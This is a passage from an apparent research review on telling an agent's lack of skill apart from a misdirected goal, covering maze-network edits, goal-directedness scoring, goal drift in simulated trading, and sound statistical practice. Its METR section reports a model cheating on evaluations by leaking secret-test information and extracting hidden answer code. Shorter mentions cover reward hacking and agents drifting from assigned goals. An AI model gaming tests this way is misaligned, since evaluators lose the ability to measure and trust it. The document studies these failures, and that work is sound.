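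Zhao points out that judging a target well requires knowing what the agent can do, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure. This complicates the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization, because an agent may choose the old corner after correctly estimating that it can't reach the cheese. Its choice of target would then result from a lack of skill, so the experimenter should also check how reachable the agent estimates the cheese to be. None of Zhao's tests included a proxy goal that had worked in training, so they demonstrate the method but not its use on a misdirected agent.

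The method can also miss a failure of perception. If the experimenter supplies the target as a position, the agent can reach the cheese without recognising it, so success shows only that it can navigate. The method also requires an agent built to accept targets, whereas the CoinRun and maze agents of Langosco and colleagues receive only an image.

### Changing activations in the maze network

If an agent has no input that specifies its target, an experimenter can try to change the target inside the network. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

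About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was, and that this activity moved with the cheese. To test whether the channels affect behaviour, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11 per cent. The network therefore detects cheese outside its usual area and uses that information, so an inability to detect moved cheese cannot be the general explanation for its failures.

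They then removed the cheese and set a single activation in one channel to a high value at a chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze. The edit changes one of 32,768 activations and none of the network's weights, so it almost certainly didn't teach the network to navigate. That is the method's main advantage over retraining, which can create the skill it is supposed to detect.

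The published score does not say how often the mouse arrived. For a target $t$ steps away along the only direct path, Mini and colleagues calculated

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy takes the correct action at step $i$. This is a kind of average probability per step. A policy choosing at random among its five actions would score 0.2. Averaged over all the open squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

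A high score can hide a failure at a single junction. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the policy takes the correct action with probability 0.9 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at the junction where the path leaves the route to the corner. The score is about 0.72, higher than either published average, even though the mouse almost always takes the wrong turn. Anyone repeating the experiment should also count how often the mouse arrives.

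The edits raised the score at every distance, but they worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. The mouse may be unable to find its way to those squares, or the corner may still attract it more strongly. Removing the corner's attraction would help to decide between these explanations, and Mini and colleagues tried an edit that might have removed it. They recorded how activations changed when they extended the maze towards the top right, and called the difference the "top-right vector". Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They built a "cheese vector" in the same way, from mazes with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect.

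The two vectors could therefore push the network towards the proxy goal but not the intended one. The evidence that the network could have pursued distant cheese comes from the single-channel and 11-channel edits, and it is weakest for the squares where the network most often failed.

These edits have the same limitation as supplying a target, because the experimenter activates a channel at a chosen square and the network doesn't have to recognise the cheese. For this network, the replacement experiment had already shown that real cheese activates the same channels. In a CoinRun agent, an experimenter would first have to find channels that respond to a coin in the middle of a level, and such channels may not exist.

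The later edits to Sokoban networks tested whether a plan controls behaviour, not whether a misdirected agent could return to its intended goal.

### Experiments that come close to the retraining test

When Langosco et al. and Shah et al. varied the coin's position in training, they trained separate agents, whose results cannot show what the misdirected agent had already learned. The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization, including these, did not compare a retrained agent with a fresh one.

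The tree-chopping agent described by Shah and colleagues keeps learning even after it destroys its forest. Its slow recovery is poor evidence that it lacked the ability to chop sustainably, because an empty forest gives any agent almost nothing to learn from. A useful comparison would train the agent and a newly initialized network in identical forests that still have a few trees.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a coin-seeking agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, then had it continue learning on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information. The agent used a special algorithm, so its success doesn't show how quickly the standard agent would learn to collect moved coins.

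*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes an attempt to correct a maze agent by resuming its training with a second reward based on a language model's preferences. The additional training used the original kind of maze, with the cheese still in the upper right. The experiment therefore tests whether better feedback on familiar mazes can change the agent's goal, whereas the quick-tuning criterion concerns how fast the agent learns the intended task in the new setting.

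The missing comparison would not take much computing time in CoinRun. The original agents took about 30 hours to train for 200 million steps. At that speed, training a fresh network for the 120 million steps in the invented example would take 18 hours, and retraining the misdirected agent for 6 million steps would take less than one hour. Doing each ten times would take about 190 hours.

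## Separating skill from goal in language-model agents

In an early demonstration of goal misgeneralization in a language model, Shah and colleagues used prompting rather than reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt describing a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the values of any unknown variables and then giving the answer. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

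When the expression had one or three unknowns, the model asked for the missing values and then answered. When it had none, the model still asked a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and when the user typed 6, it answered 8. Shah and colleagues described the model's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, whereas the intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible.

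The paper lists two retained skills, questioning the user and doing arithmetic. The model asked three questions when there were three unknowns, so it was not just copying the two-question format of the examples. The evidence for arithmetic is weaker because the experiment measured whether the model continued with a question or an answer, not whether the answer was right. Only the published dialogues show correct arithmetic.

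The dialogues also don't show that the model could have answered 6 + 2 straight away. An experimenter could apply the quick-tuning criterion by adding one example with no unknowns to the prompt. If the model then stopped asking redundant questions, it would have been capable of the intended task all along.

### What is missing without a maze

The Gopher test has a clear distribution shift because its ten examples act as the training setting and all have two unknowns. In most tests of language-model agents, an experimenter can't easily show that the test differs from training, because developers rarely disclose everything a model trained on. The goal is also given as text in the prompt, which the model may misread. And when the task is to write software or manage investments, no program can calculate the equivalent of a shortest path.

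Researchers can create a known shift by adding the bias themselves. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and they learned to pursue that position rather than the correct answer. The researchers then continued training without the bias and tracked the recovery step by step in several model families. The shift reversed, though unevenly. This record is close to the learning curve that the quick-tuning test requires.

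In a grid, an agent's moves can be compared with a shortest path. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes such a test of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, and a search program worked out which moves were optimal. The model chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Someone who tested it only on large mazes might have mistaken this limit on its skill for evidence that it was not pursuing the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no statistically significant difference.

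The researchers also placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, while an agent with no preference would take that path about half the time. The model may have favoured that side anyway, so a better baseline would be how often it took the same path with the key removed. Keys are useful in most games, so the model may have learned from its training text to fetch them, but checking this requires access to that text.

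### Predicting the whole task from its parts

For tasks without a map, the main current method compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test a model on the parts of a task separately, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with its actual performance.

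If $R_\pi$ is the return of the agent's policy $\pi$, $\pi_0$ a random policy, and $\Pi_c$ the set of policies with the agent's measured capabilities $c$, then

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. The scale resembles the affinity measure for the tree-chopping agent, except that its upper end depends on the agent being tested. An agent with poor skills can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

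The four tasks take place in a text world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The agent can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

| Task | What the agent must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
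| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Make the same division and build the towers, despite random disruptions | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

For the first task, Everitt and colleagues recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which added errors sampled from these to the true heights, selected the two blocks that looked tallest, and recorded the height of the tower built from them. The average height is the return they would expect from a model that fully used its measuring skill.

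Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 16.67 centimetres, and the best pair reaches 18. If a model averages four readings per block when its only task is estimating height, it will confuse the two shorter blocks about 3 per cent of the time, and its predicted tower height is 17.97 centimetres. If it takes one reading per block during the larger task, it will confuse them about 17 per cent of the time, and the predicted height falls to 17.82. Its score is (17.82 − 16.67)/(17.97 − 16.67), or about 0.88. This is still fairly high because choosing the wrong block shortens the tower by only a centimetre, so the number of readings is worth reporting too.

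Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks were small enough to be uncertain. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

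The clearest evidence is that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far worse than its measuring skill predicted.

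The larger task also gives the model a longer text to track, which could lower performance by itself. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time in a single conversation and then asked for the tower. The models generally did better than on the unguided task, even though the text was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

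The researchers left out runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models. If those models were stuck, leaving out the runs makes them look more competent than they were and could hide a loss of skill.

### Difficulty in combining skills

The method assumes that a model with every component skill can also combine them. Research on short questions shows that models often can't. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures a "compositionality gap", the share of examples in which a model gets each of two steps right but their combination wrong. For example, a model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. Earlier research had found this gap in GPT-3 models, and the 2025 experiments confirmed it in newer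 ones.

*AgentCoMa* (2025) reports that models correctly answered an average of 51 per cent of everyday problems that combine a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. They solved both steps separately 29 percentage points more often, and this gap was as large in reasoning models as in others. In about three-quarters of their failures on the combined problems, they could do each step alone. Non-experts solved the combined problems about as often as they solved both steps separately, so the combination isn't inherently much harder.

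Applying the goal-directedness formula to these averages, with random performance taken as zero, would give a score of 51/80, or about 0.64. That score would suggest that the models were holding back, but difficulty in combining the steps is at least as plausible an explanation, because the questions are short and involve no long series of chores.

How a task combines skills also affects whether a model succeeds. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that models fail on composite tasks when the logical steps are intermixed. A tower task, where the agent can finish measuring before it starts to build, should be easier in this respect.

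Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model understands how the parts fit together. In their logs, models nearly always had the right approach, but all of them needed a nudge to recognise that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best. The guided conversation can't settle whether a model has this understanding, because the model doesn't have to organise the task or decide to measure carefully on its own.

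A finer series of hints would help separate these. *STaD* (2026) describes a method that breaks problems into steps and varies how much support the model gets. Across three benchmarks and six models, some models failed at individual steps, some managed the steps but failed to combine them, and others did every step correctly in isolation but failed to apply the steps in context. In the tower task, an experimenter could first give the model a single hint, to take five readings per block. If that closes the gap, the model could already organise the rest of the task and had just measured too little.

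Even then, a model may measure too little because it is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A model that cuts corners for this reason may be using its skills fully, but for a different purpose. Their score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish such a model from one that makes little effort towards any goal.

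### Measuring a tendency apart from an ability

To measure a tendency such as caution or haste, an experimenter needs tasks easy enough that skill doesn't limit the result. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, built such tests for language models. One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the certain $10, and one that is too reckless takes the 1 per cent chance of $500.

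More ability always helps, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an "ideal band" between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. For a model whose tendency has strength $\theta$,

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The constant $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. The model succeeds about half the time at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve, which only rises.

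The width of the band works like the extra distance in a detour test. Suppose a model likes red and must choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. Even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong liking does if it holds $200. An experimenter can estimate how strong the preference is by varying the amounts.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed the tendencies of six families of models in both directions and estimated the strength of each tendency from the models' answers. The estimates predicted the models' behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. Another language model, GPT-4.1, set the bands by rating each question against a written scale, so its errors carry over into the estimates.

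The same approach could help with the block towers. If a model's tendency to hurry, measured on trivial questions, predicted how few readings it took, that would be evidence that its towers were lower because it hurried rather than because it lacked skill.

### Goal drift in long tasks

A language-model agent may begin with the right goal and depart from it later, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which sets the agent's role and instructions, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal without directly telling it to switch.

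Every test run had a matching baseline run without this pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in the right stocks in the baseline run and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the drift score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that invests 80 per cent of its budget correctly without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. Measuring against the no-pressure baseline keeps the experimenter from counting the agent's ordinary mistakes as drift.

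With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that told them to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no drifting purchases in 240 such runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit.

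The drift score doesn't fully separate a changed goal from a loss of skill, because an agent that leaves its money uninvested also counts as drifting. In one test, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings to see whether it would copy them. An agent that copied them could no longer use the trading tools, so it would get the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal. To separate the two failures, an experimenter could record how much money went into the right stocks, the wrong stocks and neither, and how many trades failed.

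In that test, drift rose with the number of random messages, but it rose much less when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with equally long filler text. They concluded that agents drift mainly because they repeat patterns from their own history, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, some drift is closer to a habit than to a new goal.

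Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, all except GPT-4o mini kept pursuing the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But several drifted when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all the tests.

Some of the models that drifted could identify the right goal. When they took over after a long emissions phase, they put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the old environmental ones. The study's drift score depends on current holdings, so a portfolio still half in the old stocks scores 0.5 even if every new purchase is right. Menon and colleagues counted this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings.

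The wording of the prompt explains part of the drift. GPT-5-mini drifted somewhat from its goal when it wasn't told that the budget included stocks it already held, but followed the goal consistently when it was told. Since this clarification was enough, the model already had the skill to rearrange its portfolio. The other models improved little or not at all.

The result closest to goal misgeneralization comes from a test by Menon and colleagues. They let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to call for low emissions. The models nearly always followed one goal or the other for the remaining steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. Both still traded competently, so a general loss of skill is unlikely. But they may not have registered the new prompt, just as a mouse may walk past moved cheese because it doesn't recognise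 it.

Reversing the two goals is a useful control, since a general loss of skill should affect both directions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that how much programming agents drifted depended on which constraint they had to follow, and lists the models' own values as one factor, along with outside pressure and accumulated context. Arike and colleagues also found that drift differed between the two directions, but they could not tell whether the models preferred one goal or the messages supporting it were more persuasive.

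### When the skill estimate depends on the goal

In all these tests, experimenters try to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a different goal. They can also mistake a different goal for a lack of skill, because a test of skill assumes that the agent is trying to do the task as intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

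GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

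| How METR scores a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both, so even its rank depends on how METR scores the cheating.

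The estimates differ so much because a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures and 80 per cent if they count as successes. The lower rate is right only if the model could have solved none of those five tasks honestly, and the higher rate only if it could have solved them all.

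Discarding the five attempts where the model cheated leaves three successes out of five, or 60 per cent. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the tasks where it cheated, but it may have cheated because those tasks were harder. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it also had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting estimate has such a wide interval.

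Cheating also takes skill, since finding hidden source code requires some knowledge of how the test works. Goal misgeneralization requires a correct training reward, and METR's post does not describe how training rewarded dishonest solutions, so it is unclear whether the model's behaviour qualifies.

To estimate the honest success rate, an experimenter could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks where the model cheated. Stricter instructions might also work. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The repaired tasks should be no harder to solve honestly than the originals, which the experimenter could check by running a model that doesn't cheat on both versions.

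## Reaching a verdict: a worked maze example

An experimenter usually needs several of these measurements to reach a verdict. The example below is a mouse in a maze, and all the counts are invented. As in the first maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner during training, and the experimenter then moves it. Before the test, the experimenter names the corner as the suspected proxy goal and removes every level where walls cut the mouse off from the corner or the cheese.

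An episode ends when the mouse touches the cheese or after 128 steps. The experimenter records whether the mouse reaches the corner or the cheese first, or "neither" if it reaches no target in time. No mouse that reached the corner went on to the cheese.

### Five sets of 200 levels

One trained agent plays the first four sets. The reference agent in the last row has the same network design but was trained with the cheese in random places. All the sets use the same 200 wall layouts.

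| Condition | Corner | Cheese | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted (cheese in the corner) | 190: 95% (91–97) | Same place | 10: 5% (3–9) |
| Cheese moved | 160: 80% (74–85) | 24: 12% (8–17) | 16: 8% (5–13) |
| Cheese moved and invisible | 162: 81% (75–86) | 22: 11% (7–16) | 16: 8% (5–13) |
| Cheese moved, view upside down | 6: 3% (1–6) | 9: 4.5% (2–8) | 185: 92.5% (88–95) |
| Reference agent, cheese moved | 0: 0% (0–2) | 188: 94% (90–97) | 12: 6% (3–10) |

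The brackets contain 95 per cent Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual margin of error when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. If $k$ of $n$ episodes have a certain outcome, the limits are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The mouse touched the moved cheese in 12 per cent of levels when it could see it and in 11 per cent when it could not. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 7 percentage points, so seeing the cheese may still attract the mouse in a few levels.

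A paired comparison is more precise because both runs use the same mazes. Suppose the mouse touched the cheese in 20 mazes in both runs, in 4 mazes only when the cheese was visible, and in 2 mazes only when it was invisible. The difference is still 1 point, but the interval narrows to about −1 to 3 points because the mazes with the same result in both runs no longer add noise.

### Episodes that the cheese cut short

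The corner rate fell from 95 per cent to 80 per cent when the cheese moved. Any loss of skill is probably smaller than that drop, because 24 episodes ended at the cheese before the mouse could reach the corner. In the other 176 episodes, the mouse reached the corner 160 times, or 91 per cent (86–94).

Neither figure is exactly comparable with the unshifted 95 per cent. Dividing by all 200 episodes counts every episode in which the mouse touched the cheese as a failure to reach the corner, although the mouse may have been heading straight there. Dividing by 176 assumes that the mouse would have done as well in the interrupted episodes as in the rest. That may be too generous, because a lost mouse covers more of the maze and is more likely to bump into the cheese, which could remove some of its worst episodes from the calculation.

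The true rate must be between 80 and 92 per cent. It is 80 per cent if the mouse would have missed the corner in all 24 interrupted episodes, and 92 per cent (184 out of 200) if it would have reached the corner in all of them. The drop from 95 per cent in these mazes is therefore between 3 and 15 points. The 91 per cent figure is the closer comparison, but a claim of retained skill is safer if it also holds at 80 per cent.

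The experimenter can avoid the problem by rerunning the levels with cheese that stays visible but does not end the episode, and logging each touch. Alternatively, before running the agent, the experimenter can use a program to find the levels where the cheese blocks the way to the corner. If there are 23 such levels among the 200, blocking would explain nearly all of the mouse's 24 touches. The experimenter can leave those levels out of every condition, which is fairer than leaving out episodes based on how they ended.

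### Which claims the counts support

The table applies the four claims from the start to these counts.

| Claim | What the counts show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the intended goal | It gets the moved cheese in 12 per cent of levels, and the reference agent gets it in 94 per cent | Nothing important for this agent |
| Its skill persists | It reaches the corner in at least 80 per cent of levels, but in only 3 per cent with its view upside down | Route lengths, and the corner rate of a random policy |
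| Its behaviour serves some other goal | It usually reaches the place the experimenter named in advance | Route lengths, and tests against rivals such as "go up and right" |
| It could have pursued the intended goal | Almost nothing | Retraining data |

The upside-down run can't replace a random policy as the baseline. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall may reach the corner less often than one that wanders, so 3 per cent could be too low. If a random policy reached the corner in 60 per cent of these levels within 128 steps, a rate of 80 per cent would be much less impressive.

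The last claim needs retraining data because the reference agent is a different network from the original mouse.

The verdict so far is that the mouse has probably kept most of its ability to cross a maze and usually goes to where the cheese used to be. If its routes are also direct, this would count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the verdict depends on the retraining.

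### A mixed result

Now suppose that, with the cheese moved, the mouse reaches the corner in 96 levels, the cheese in 24 and neither in 80. Its average score is the same as before, because it still gets the cheese in 12 per cent of levels. But it now reaches the corner in 48 per cent (41–55) and neither place in 40 per cent (33–47), so it would be inaccurate to say simply that it kept its skill or that it lost it.

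The experimenter can look for a pattern in the levels. The table shows one possible pattern, with the levels split by how close the cheese is to the mouse's usual route.

| Position of the cheese | Corner | Cheese | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the route (100 levels) | 84 | 4 | 12 |
| Near the route (100 levels) | 12 | 20 | 68 |

On this split, the mouse navigates well until it comes near the cheese, then usually reaches neither target. It may be wavering between two goals, or an unfamiliar sight may be disrupting its policy. If the failures disappear when the cheese is invisible, the sight of the cheese caused them. If they persist, the experimenter should look for another difference between the two groups of levels. The experimenter found this pattern by searching the data, so they should confirm it on new levels in either case.

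Averages over several trained agents can hide a similar split. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 agents with the same algorithm to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The average final return was about −425, but a typical agent scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250, so the average described neither group well. A set of maze agents would also average 50 per cent if half of them always reached the corner and the other half always got stuck.

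### Choosing the proxy after watching the agent

The corner result is convincing partly because the experimenter named the corner before the test. Someone who watches the mouse first and then looks for a goal that fits will often find one. If an experimenter tests 20 goals that have no influence on the mouse, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one goal passes.

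A proxy chosen this way often comes with qualifications that match particular episodes. In the keys game, Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". This is reasonable, but "sometimes" rules out very little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a more exact proxy for their own keys game, with a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest. Even this can fit a wide range of behaviour if the experimenter chooses $\eta$ after seeing it, because the proxy rewards almost only keys when $\eta$ is near 0 and almost only chests when $\eta$ is near 1.

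The remedy is to write down the proxy and its settings before the test. If the experimenter notices an unexpected goal in the recordings, they can still test it on fresh levels, where an accidental fit should mostly disappear. When there are many candidates, each test also needs a stricter threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, mentions the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, limiting each test to a 0.25 per cent chance of a false positive keeps the overall chance below 5 per cent.

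### Leaving out episodes

Excluding episodes can make a mixed result look clear. If the experimenter drops the 80 "neither" episodes in the mixed result as technical failures, 96 of the remaining 120 end at the corner. This 80 per cent rate is the same as in the original result, where the mouse rarely got stuck, so the exclusion removes the evidence that the two agents differ.

The gem-and-line experiment showed that even a sensible exclusion can favour one side if the experimenter doesn't apply the matching exclusion to the other. A good exclusion rule, such as "no open path to the corner", depends only on the level, and the experimenter fixes it in advance. Reporting the full counts next to the filtered ones shows readers how much the rule matters.

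The time limit can act as a hidden exclusion. A mouse that needs 150 steps to reach the corner counts as "neither" under a limit of 128 steps and as "corner" under a limit of 200. Short limits can also hide how badly a stuck agent performs. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on the car task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With the shorter limits, its average performance looked better and its runs looked more alike, because the worst episodes ended early. All the runs in a comparison should have the same limit, and the experimenter should check whether a longer one changes the verdict.

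### Leaving out trained agents

Experimenters sometimes exclude whole agents too. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of each group of ten agents, leaving eight that each played 100 episodes.

Dropping the highest- and lowest-scoring agents treats good and bad luck alike and makes the average less sensitive to a single odd run. But for this diagnosis, the odd run may be the most informative. The lowest-scoring agent could be one that lost its skill after the shift, or the one that pursued the proxy most consistently. Suppose nine maze agents reach the corner in 90 per cent of levels and the tenth in only 5 per cent, for an average of 81.5 per cent. Dropping the tenth agent and one of the others raises the average to 90 per cent and hides the tenth agent's low score.

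Such collapses do occur. In a simple navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of the agents trained with DQN, a widely used algorithm, did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including no such agent. In another task, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and others learned to jump straight off a cliff. Patterson and colleagues argue that dropping these agents would only hide the algorithm's shortcomings.

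Keeping only the best agents is worse. When Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a published comparison that had used five runs, they came closest to the original results by selecting the best 5 of their 30 runs. They call this bad practice and did it only to attempt the reproduction. The match shows how much selection can inflate a result, though it doesn't show that the original team selected its runs.

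The remedy is to report every agent, including any left out of the main average. If there is room to show only one, the experimenter should choose it without looking at its results. Shah and colleagues picked a run at random for their tree-chopping figures, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the first of eight agents for their maps of cheese positions.

### Counting levels when only agents are independent

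The intervals in the worked example describe how one mouse would do in more mazes of the same kind, not how other mice with the same training would behave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls results from a single seed "an anecdote".

Running more levels does not solve this problem. Suppose the experimenter trains ten agents and tests each on 200 levels. Eight reach the corner in 90 per cent of levels and two in 40 per cent, so the average is 80 per cent. Treating all 2,000 episodes as independent gives an interval of about 78 to 82 per cent. But each agent's episodes share the same network, so there are only ten independent observations for a claim about the training method.

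If $\bar M$ is the average of the $n$ agents' rates and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation, the usual interval is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For ten agents, $t$ is 2.262. The standard deviation here is about 21 points, so the interval runs from 65 to 95 per cent. It is more than seven times as wide as the first interval.

This formula assumes that the agents' rates roughly follow a bell curve, which these clearly do not. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default. The experimenter draws ten agents at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval, here 65 to 90 per cent. Each draw must keep all of an agent's episodes together. Shah and colleagues used the bootstrap for the monster game but do not specify whether they resampled the eight agents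 or their 800 episodes. Resampling the episodes could make the interval much too narrow.

The bootstrap can't make up for having too few agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested it on scores combined across several tasks and reports that the intervals were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. The maze example shows why. If one in five agents gets stuck, a sample of three has a 51 per cent chance of including no stuck agents, and resampling those three cannot add one.

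*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) says small experiments remain common. It distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes how much agents differ, from the confidence interval, which describes how uncertain their average is. Training more agents narrows the interval but doesn't change how much the agents differ. The paper's formula for the interval uses 1.96 in place of $t$, which makes little difference with many agents. With three agents, the correct multiplier is 4.303, so the formula gives an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

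Readers also need to check what an error band represents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues shade one standard error across agents, and with eight agents, a 95 per cent interval would be about 2.4 times as wide.

Even if all ten agents go to the old corner, up to 26 per cent of agents with the same training could behave differently, at the 95 per cent confidence limit. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, the experimenter would need 59 agents, all going to the old corner.

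### Setting the threshold for competence afterwards

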